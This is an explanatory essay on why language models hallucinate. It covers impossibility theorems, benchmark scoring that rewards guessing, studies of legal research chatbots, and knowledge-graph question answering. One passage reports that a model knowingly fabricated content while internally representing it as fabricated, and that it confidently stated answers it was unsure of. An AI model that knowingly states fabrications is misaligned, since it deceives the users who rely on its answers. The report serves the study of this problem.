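In version 1, model A gets question 0 wrong, model B question 1 and model C question 2. However long the list is, each model is wrong where its row meets the diagonal. The truth is still computable, because a program can run the relevant model and add one to its answer. More training does not help, because each stage of training has its own row, and Xu and colleagues arrange the list so that no stage has seen the answer to its diagonal question.

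One mistake per model might not matter much, and in version 1 model A gets the other two questions right. In version 2, model A is wrong on every question, model B is wrong from question 1 onwards, and model C is wrong from question 2 onwards. The pattern continues down the list, so every model makes infinitely many mistakes.

The same argument works for a list containing only one model at its various stages of training. Xu and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning and self-checking cannot eliminate hallucination in any language model, since a model that does these things is still a computable function. The same conclusion applies to an ensemble of models, which counts as one large model.

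### What the diagonal argument leaves open

The correct answers in the table don't describe anything and were chosen only to make the models wrong. The theorem proves that for every model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong, but not that arithmetic or a shop's refund policy is such a truth. A pocket calculator also implements a computable function, so it too would be wrong under some possible truth, such as one in which 3 + 8 is not 11, even though it does ordinary arithmetic correctly.

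Xu and colleagues extend their result to real models, arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. This seems hasty, because users want correct answers to particular questions and do not need a model that can match every computable function. The extension is more convincing for a model that people treat as able to solve any problem. The paper lists some problems that broad classes of programs cannot solve. For example, no program can decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic (the logic of the Socrates example), whether one entails the other.

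The paper's experiments do less to support the theorem. Xu and colleagues asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, and counted a model as successful if any of its three attempts was complete. The two best, both versions of GPT-4, succeeded with strings of six letters but failed at seven, where the full list has 128 strings. Those models are long out of date. A few lines of code can print all 128 strings, so the failures showed that the models were unreliable, not that they had reached a limit of computation.

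Infinitely many errors can also be harmless. If a model failed on every question longer than a million words and on no others, it would make infinitely many errors and no user would ever see one. Atsushi Suzuki and three co-authors reply to Xu along these lines in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). In a set of slides, *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, Suzuki describes the inevitability results as concerning the worst case.

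The treatment of abstention is another gap. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever f(s) is something else. Yet Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They argue that once it answers a question from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. That is true, but the answer may still be correct in the world the user asked about.

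Xu and colleagues write that their theorem is "inapplicable" to models that use knowledge graphs, databases or symbolic reasoning, because these supply information about f that does not come from training examples. They think such tools may be effective, but leave open whether the tools can work at the scale of real-world tasks.

Adding tools does not by itself exempt a language model from the proof. A model joined to a fixed database and a solver is still a single program, so it can have its own row in the table, and somebody can still choose a truth that contradicts it. The tools help only if they contain information about the truth in question, such as the correct refund period for questions about refunds.

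### Writing true statements and recognising them

The other proof concerns how often a model makes errors. In it, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech generalise Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Its central idea is that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Take all the plausible statements in some domain, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that the training text contains only valid statements. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are random errors, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. A language model can take this test with no further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|,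 where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model counts as having accepted the statement. Otherwise it counts as having rejected it. The theorem is:

> error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of calibration. It is the difference between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two shares differed, the model could fit the text better by scaling the probabilities of accepted statements up or down.

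To prove this, suppose the model wrongly accepts a fraction a of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least a when it writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction b of the training text. If the model is calibrated, rejected statements make up about a fraction b of its output. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this rejected portion, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be rejected errors. The error rate in writing is therefore at least a + b, less the two correction terms. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so a + b is twice the error rate on the test.

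A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term |V|/|E| in the version of the theorem that covers questions is about half a percentage point. If nothing in the training text helps a model tell the right date from the wrong ones, its error rate on the test will be close to one half, and the theorem predicts that almost every answer it writes will be wrong.

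A model can also fail the test because it is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one. A better procedure would therefore fix the error without more training text about the word.

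### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training text. For example, a text might contain ten statements about birthdays, with six giving Einstein's, two giving Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. The singleton rate, the fraction of statements about people who appear only once, is then 20%.

The singleton rate also estimates the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the text will give dates for new people about as often as the text does, and nearly all those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once.

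The full theorem contains corrections that matter for small samples. With N training statements, and with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

> singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million statements, this guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%. With 100 million statements the guarantee rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best that such a model can do.

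All of this applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. By their theorem, a model with no errors must have a large δ, so it must not imitate its training text too closely and has to say "I don't know" where the text would give a date.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could teach a model to do this in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. Nine of the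 ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions to each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at a target of 50%, three points at 75% (the paper misprints this as two) and nine points at 90%. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

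### A table and a calculator

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system to show that hallucination is avoidable. The system uses a table to answer stored questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The system can only answer from the table, answer from the calculator, or say "I don't know". If the table is accurate and the calculator works, it never states a falsehood, because "I don't know" makes no claim about the subject of the question. Under Xu's definition, "I don't know" would still be a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers is about whether an abstention counts as a hallucination.

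The guarantee holds only if the table is correct and up to date, and each question has a single meaning. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobiles. A table lookup can't determine which kind of phone the user meant unless the question specifies it.

The system also answers few of the questions people ask. Its calculator can handle infinitely many sums, but people rarely type well-formed sums into a chatbot. "If I cancel on 1 March, when do I get my money?" requires only simple addition, yet the system would reply "I don't know". It would give the same reply to "What's gold's symbol?" because the wording doesn't match the entry in the table.

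An engineer could add a language model to match questions that mean the same thing. The system would then answer far more questions, but it could also match the wrong ones and make mistakes even though every entry in the table is correct. For example, it might return "Au" when asked for the symbol for gold in alchemy, which was a circle with a dot in the middle.

The table avoids hallucination because it covers a fixed list of questions. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) links the inevitability of hallucination to an open world, where questions that nobody prepared for keep arriving. The table-and-calculator system can avoid hallucination in such a world only by declining to answer those questions.

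### Coverage against error

An invented set of 100 questions illustrates the downside of answering more. The system has exact answers to 20 of them in its table. A language model has a 95% chance of answering each of another 30 correctly, and a 70% chance for each of 30 more. The remaining 20 are about strangers' birthdays, so each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The table below gives the expected results as the system answers more of the questions, with total scores at confidence targets of 50% and 90% in the last two columns.

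| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact entries only | 20% | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Also those at 95% | 50% | 48.5 | 1.5 | 3% | 47 | 35 |
| Also those at 70% | 80% | 69.5 | 10.5 | 13% | 59 | −25 |
| Everything | 100% | 69.6 | 30.4 | 30% | 39 | −204 |

If errors carry no penalty, the best policy is to answer everything, although nearly all of the last 20 guesses are wrong. If the penalty is one point per error, the system should stop before the birthdays. If it is nine points, the system should stop after the questions at 95%. Only the first row has no errors, and it leaves 80 questions unanswered.

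In general, a sensible system starts with the questions it is most confident about, so each further group of answers has a higher error rate than the last. The share of wrong answers therefore rises with coverage, staying at zero only while every added answer is certain. Amazon's policy checker likewise accepts lower coverage to avoid errors when it withholds approval from answers it cannot prove.

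A developer can lower the error rate in two ways. One is to make the system abstain more, which moves it up the table and reduces coverage. The other is to improve the system, for instance by adding entries to its table or by training the model until the questions at 70% rise to 95%. This can reduce errors without reducing coverage. If an error rate is published without a coverage figure, readers can't tell which of the two the developer did.

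### Error rates without a symbolic part

Laboratories have made progress by both routes using training alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on 41 topics. The model answers without web search or a database. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, so at most 21.5% of its responses were wrong, and fewer if it abstained at all.

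Mythos 5.1's predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. This corresponds to moving down the table in the invented example, with little change in overall performance. Both models scored higher than every other Claude model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. In another test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a search, but no working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's responses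 failed to disclose that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's.

In 2025, OpenAI compared models on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. Its o3 model got 12.7% of factual claims wrong, and gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% wrong. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. Correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so most of the improvement did not come from saying less. Browsing gave both models access to sources, but no symbolic program checked what they wrote.

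Training has not eliminated hallucination, and some of the remaining errors have little to do with missing knowledge. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. Anthropic also studied Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found cases in which the model made something up while internally representing it as fabricated. Neither impossibility theorem makes these errors inevitable, since the model already has the information it would need to abstain.

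### Which premises a hybrid system breaks

Xu's theorem assumes that a system learns about the truth only from examples, and that the truth could be any computable function. Neither assumption holds for a calculator doing sums, because its designers built in the rules of arithmetic and those rules don't vary. The same is true of a correct database for the facts it holds.

Every hybrid system is still subject to the limits of computation. Neither a solver nor a language model can decide every question of entailment in first-order logic. But a sound solver can return "unknown" when its time runs out, whereas a language model might give a false answer. Any program that always stops and never gives a wrong verdict on these questions must leave infinitely many of them undecided.

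The most important premise in Kalai and colleagues' theorem is calibration. A checker that replaces every unsupported answer with "I don't know" deliberately violates this premise, because the system's output no longer resembles the training text. A database also makes the singleton rate irrelevant to the facts it contains, since a program can look up a birthday recorded once as reliably as Einstein's. But a language model that has learned to abstain also violates the calibration premise, without any symbolic part. The symbolic part adds a basis for answering or abstaining that does not depend on the model's confidence.

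When a language model translates a question for a solver, the theorem may apply to the translation. The proof does not require statements to be in English, so they could be logical formulas. The valid statements would then be the faithful translations of a sentence, and the errors would be the well-formed but mistaken ones. A calibrated base model that was poor at telling these apart would often write the wrong formula. A model with further training may do much better, but the solver does not contribute to that improvement.

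A system that retrieves documents and lets the model write the answer breaks even fewer of the proofs' premises. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring also applies to these systems. If a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", the model still scores higher by guessing.

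## Legal research tools tied to case-law databases

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the market for the commercial databases where American lawyers find cases and statutes. In late 2023 both companies began selling chatbots that search these databases and write answers with citations. The chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, with no solver to draw or check the conclusions. They therefore provide a test of grounding alone, with an unusually good collection of sources.

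In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools, for which they filed their questions with an outside body in advance. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis launched its chatbot, Lexis+ AI, with a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and later advertised them as 100% hallucination-free. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, went further, advertising that its assistant "does not make up facts" because it would answer from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw.

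Mike Dahn, the head of product management at Westlaw, said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site, printed the rest of his answer, in which he said the company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". Another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false. Under that definition, a tool that rarely invents cases or statutes can still hallucinate often.

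### Questions and grades

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions of four kinds:

- 80 were general research questions, including 20 practice questions for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the place or the date, for example because courts in different regions disagree or a court has overturned an earlier case.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.
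- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

They put these questions to Lexis+ AI, to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and to Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practical guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 without a database. One of three graders marked each answer by hand. A fourth grader, who had not seen the first marks, regraded 48 answers and agreed with those marks on 85.4% of them.

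The grades combine two judgments: whether the answer is correct, and whether its citations support it.

| Reply to "Does the Constitution protect a right to same-sex marriage?" | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
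| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

An answer therefore counts as a hallucination if it contains a factual error or cites a source that does not support the key claim it is cited for. "Grounded" is meant in the legal sense, so graders would also mark an answer as a hallucination if it accurately repeated a judgment from the wrong state or one that a higher court has since overruled.

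### How often the tools were wrong

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of answers that were not incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions in Magesh and colleagues' study, according to the study's chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools hallucinated less, but two of them did so partly by answering less often. Among direct answers alone, neither Thomson Reuters tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI but gave an accurate answer less than a third as often. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to GPT-4,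 because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and longer answers have more opportunities for error. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote at Westlaw's length, about 26% of its responses would contain an error. By this rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools.

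### Real cases and unsupported claims

Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that when a lender receives the collateral behind a fraudulent loan, part of the loan money has been returned. The case is real and addresses this question, but the Supreme Court held the opposite, because the property returned has to be the property the banks lost, which was money, not the collateral. A program that checked only the case name, court and year would not have caught the error.

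In another test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by Judge Brinkema of a federal court in Virginia. The search probably matched on similar words, since the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order contains the word "judge" nine times. The decision was not notable either, as only one later opinion outside the case's own history had cited it.

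A trial question about abortion law, which did not count towards the results, shows how LexisNexis's promise can hold even when the answer is false. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The citation had a working link to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. The link carried a favourable symbol from Shepard's, LexisNexis's service for tracking whether a case is still good law. The model took the old rule from a description of *Casey* in *Reynolds*.

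LexisNexis has since written that it promises only that all linked citations are free of hallucination, "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

A program can use an exact lookup to check that a case exists. Checking that the case supports a claim requires reading the opinion and separating what the court decided from what one side argued, or from a description of older law. In these tools, the language model did this reading, since retrieval does not.

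Filtering citations can hide an error. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point, and its chatbot never cited a flagged case in the graded answers. But it did state rules from overruled cases without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes the text first, then adds citations and leaves out the flagged ones. If so, the filter leaves the false statement in place and removes the reader's best clue that it is false.

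The graders could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they could suggest what caused the errors. Many hallucinated answers had more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. In one reasoning error, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Better search would not have prevented this error, because the model already had the right passage.

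A third cause was authority that did not apply, because it came from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerned the wrong statute, or was no longer good law. It contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 23% of Westlaw's. Explicit rules might help here. Westlaw's tool once claimed that a Nebraska Supreme Court case had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. A program with a simple rule about the hierarchy of courts could reject that claim if it had extracted it correctly, but such a rule would not have caught the mistake about *Robers*.

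### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that it had built Ask Practical Law AI to search its own guides, not statutes and judgments, and to decline other questions. One of the study's example questions was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI failed to point out that she had not. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected the mistake.

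Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had not granted three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access. The researchers ran their questions on the tool in late May and rechecked every answer they had graded as a hallucination, with nearly identical results. Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal products.

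Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. His objection to the sample is fair, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and write that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work.

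But the choice of questions would have to explain a very large gap. Even if every incomplete answer counted as a success, Westlaw's tool would score only 67%. The false-premise questions, the strangest in the set, did not lower the scores, since accuracy was highest on them. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions such as those from the bar exam. Dahn's reply did not include the company's questions or grading rules, so outsiders cannot tell what its 90% figure measures.

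LexisNexis told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted it and had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination, and that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate. The company had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after the tests. The journal article mentions the new version but makes no claims about it.

### Tests since 2024

These results describe products from early 2024, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution. Later tests show that general chatbots have caught up on accuracy. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing which product had produced each answer. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. The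 specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

All four also scored higher than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. However, Vals AI tests only products whose makers agree to take part, and it lets them withdraw before publication. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI were not in the test, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent.

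*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both companies' tools for surveying the law of all fifty states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. By the official answer key, half of the provisions Westlaw's tool reported did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions that did.

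Many of Westlaw's errors resembled the one about *Robers*. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool answered yes for 21 states where the correct answer in the key was no, and for 20 of those states it had misread the law. Sometimes it mistook a child support statute for one about food stamps. The statutes were real but did not authorize the deduction.

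Ho and his co-authors also built a rival tool, STARA, which came first with 83%. Its score rose to 92% after they found that 135 of its 181 supposed false positives were real provisions that government lawyers had left out of the answer key. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so the comparison is biased towards STARA. The bias is probably small in Westlaw's case, since only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right in a check of three questions. Westlaw's tool also accepted no more than 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

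The two tests show that misreading real sources remained a problem, but neither used the 2024 definition of hallucination, so they do not show whether the rates of 17% and 33% have fallen. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the Westlaw or Lexis assistant might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says".

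*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that evaluators check whether a cited authority supports the particular claim, in the right jurisdiction and court and on the right date, rather than treat a real citation as a sign of reliability. Lawyers already have a duty to check this, but many do not. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Afane and colleagues attribute most of the incidents reported by the time of their study to consumer chatbots, not to the legal databases. But *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted using legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

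## Answering questions from a knowledge graph

The legal chatbots had to get their facts from court opinions, and many of their errors came from misreading real opinions. A knowledge graph should leave less to misread, because its editors have already broken the facts into triples of subject, relation and object. Wikidata, a public graph maintained by volunteers, also gives each item and relation its own code, so two people with the same name have different codes. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (2025) gives the examples of Q76 for Barack Obama and P26 for the relation "spouse".

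### One question, three methods

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, use the question "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?" Ferguson is a historian, and the answer is the writer Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Two triples in Freebase, a large graph that Google has since closed, lead from him to her:

> (Niall Ferguson, children, Thomas Ferguson)
>
> (Thomas Ferguson, parents, Ayaan Hirsi Ali)

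One way to use these triples is to have a language model write a formal query, which the database then runs. SPARQL is the standard query language for graphs such as Wikidata, and Cypher does the same job for some others. In simplified SPARQL, the query could be:

```
SELECT ?wife WHERE {
  Niall_Ferguson  children  ?child .
  ?child  parents  ?wife .
  FILTER (?wife != Niall_Ferguson)
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the database to fill. The database finds all of Ferguson's children and then all of their parents. The last line excludes Ferguson, who is also their parent. The database returns every match and nothing else, so this step is sound. But the query matches any other parent of Ferguson's children, who need not be his wife. If he had a child with a former partner, the database would correctly return her name too.

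Graph-based retrieval works like the legal tools but retrieves triples instead of court opinions. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) describes how a program writes the triples about Ferguson as a line of text and adds it to the prompt. The model will probably answer "Ayaan Hirsi Ali", but it can still write another name.

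The method in Luo and colleagues' paper restricts what the model can write. A path is a chain of triples in which each triple starts where the last one ended, and the model may write only paths that exist in the graph, such as:

> Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

Without the restriction, the model invented a path through a daughter called Mabel Rose Ferguson and gave the wrong woman as the answer. With it, the model wrote the path above and answered correctly.

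### How the restriction works

Before the model writes anything, a program finds the entity that the question mentions and lists every path of up to two steps that starts there. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into the model's tokens, and stores all the lines in a prefix tree. In a prefix tree, lines that begin the same way share a branch until the point where they differ. A small piece of the tree for Ferguson might look like this:

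```
Niall Ferguson
 ├─ children → Thomas Ferguson
 │              └─ parents ─┬→ Ayaan Hirsi Ali
 │                          └→ Niall Ferguson
 └─ place of birth → Glasgow
```

The model still computes a probability for every possible next token. The program multiplies that probability by 1 if the text so far plus the new token begins a stored path, and by 0 otherwise. After "Niall Ferguson → children →", the model may give "Mabel" a fairly high probability, but no stored path continues that way, so the probability becomes zero.

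The program lifts the restriction once the path is complete, and the model then writes a provisional answer freely. Luo and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to do this, and had it produce ten paths and ten provisional answers for each question. A general model, either ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, then read all of these and wrote the final answer, also without restriction. The process took an average of 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 16.1 seconds for Think-on-Graph, a system in which a language model explores the graph step by step.

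### Real paths and wrong answers

Luo and colleagues promise "zero reasoning hallucination" in their abstract, shortened to "zero hallucination" in the introduction. By this they mean that every path the model generates exists in the graph. The table compares this measure with how often the answers were correct, with ChatGPT as the final model. The questions come from two sets built on Freebase, WebQSP (1,628 test questions) and CWQ (3,531 more complicated ones).

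| Measure | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that exist in the graph | 100% | 100% |
| Questions with at least one correct answer in the output | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| Average share of the answers given that were correct | 80.0% | 61.1% |
| F1, a score that falls for wrong answers and for missed ones | 73.2 | 60.9 |

Luo and colleagues calculated the 100% figure only over questions that the system answered correctly. It would have been 100% for the other questions too, because the program allows only paths that exist in the graph. The figure therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but readers can't use it to judge how far to trust an answer. For 27.3% of the CWQ questions, the system used paths that exist in the graph and still gave no correct answer.

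In one failure, the question was which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. The model wrote a path from Bligh to a government position she had held, and from there to that office's jurisdiction, Queensland. The system answered "Queensland", but the correct answer in the test set was the electoral district of South Brisbane. The path exists, but it shows where Bligh held office, not which electorate she represents. The prefix tree contains no information about the user's question, so it can't rule out an irrelevant path.

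The Ferguson example has the same gap, although the answer is right. The path establishes that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a child, but not that they are married, so a checker that tested for entailment would reject the answer.

Luo and colleagues also ran the system without the restriction. On WebQSP, both the answers and the paths got worse. On CWQ, the harder set, the share of correct answers with a real path fell to 48.1%, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. The restriction therefore made the explanations for CWQ answers more accurate but had little effect on how many answers were correct.

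Part of the reason may be that models do not always use the path they have written. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa but correctly answered Mobile, Alabama, presumably using what it had learned in training. A model can also ignore a true path in this way and answer incorrectly.

When Luo and colleagues removed the unrestricted final model and used the provisional answers instead, the share of correct answers on CWQ fell from 61.1% to 32.8%. The final model therefore removed many of the wrong answers, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

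These accuracy figures are less certain than they look, because the answer keys are poor. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) checked samples of both test sets and judged only 52% of the WebQSP answers and 49.33% of the CWQ answers correct. Some questions were also badly posed. For example, Bligh left parliament in 2012, so the question about her electorate no longer has a correct answer. Some of the system's answers may therefore have been wrongly marked as correct or incorrect.

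### Queries that look up the wrong thing

When a model writes a formal query, the database produces the answer, so the model can't ignore the evidence. The model still has to choose the right codes for entities and relations. *MEBench* (2025), a benchmark for questions about several entities, describes two frequent mistakes in queries drafted by GPT-4. One is picking the wrong entity, such as Java the island instead of Java the programming language. The other is picking the wrong relation, such as P19 (place of birth) instead of P20 (place of death).

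*SAGA* (2026) counted such mistakes among the wrong answers of an earlier query-writing system, SPINACH. Of the 111 wrong answers on two test sets, 37 (33%) involved the wrong entity. Another 41 (37%) used a relation that could not apply to its subject, such as a relation for biological species applied to a person. A program can catch this second kind of error by checking types, and *SAGA* does so while the model is building the query. But a type check would not catch a query that used "place of birth" when the question asked for "place of death", because both relations link a person to a place.

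Models also fill in codes from memory. In one test in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), a model asked to write a query for an imaginary graph used the correct Wikidata code instead of the one it had been given. This helps when the graph is Wikidata, but in a company's private graph the remembered code would refer to nothing or to something else.

In the remaining 33 of SPINACH's wrong answers (30%), the query had the right entity and relations but the wrong structure. For example, it might leave out a step or apply the wrong calculation to the results. *CypherBench* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B often reversed the direction of a relation. If a model did this in the first line of the Ferguson query, the database would look up Ferguson's parents, then their parents, and return his grandparents as candidates for his wife.

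The database gives no error message in such cases, since the query is valid and has a correct answer. *GGC* (2026) reports that after its developers trained a model to write SPARQL, many of the remaining errors were queries that ran but had the wrong meaning. Someone who knows SPARQL can at least read the query and find the mistake, which is harder with an answer that a model wrote from a list of triples.

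### Missing facts

Even a perfect query fails if the fact isn't in the graph. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, Luo and colleagues' system answered "Ken Barlow". Freebase had no triple leading to the actor, William Roache. When the model writes a path, it must choose one from the tree, even if none answers the question.

Sometimes a missing fact can be worked out from others. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, give the example of Justin Bieber's brother. A graph may contain the triple hasBrother(Justin Bieber, Jaxon Bieber), which answers the question directly. If it doesn't, a system can combine two others:

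> hasParent(Justin Bieber, Jeremy Bieber)
>
> hasChild(Jeremy Bieber, Jaxon Bieber)

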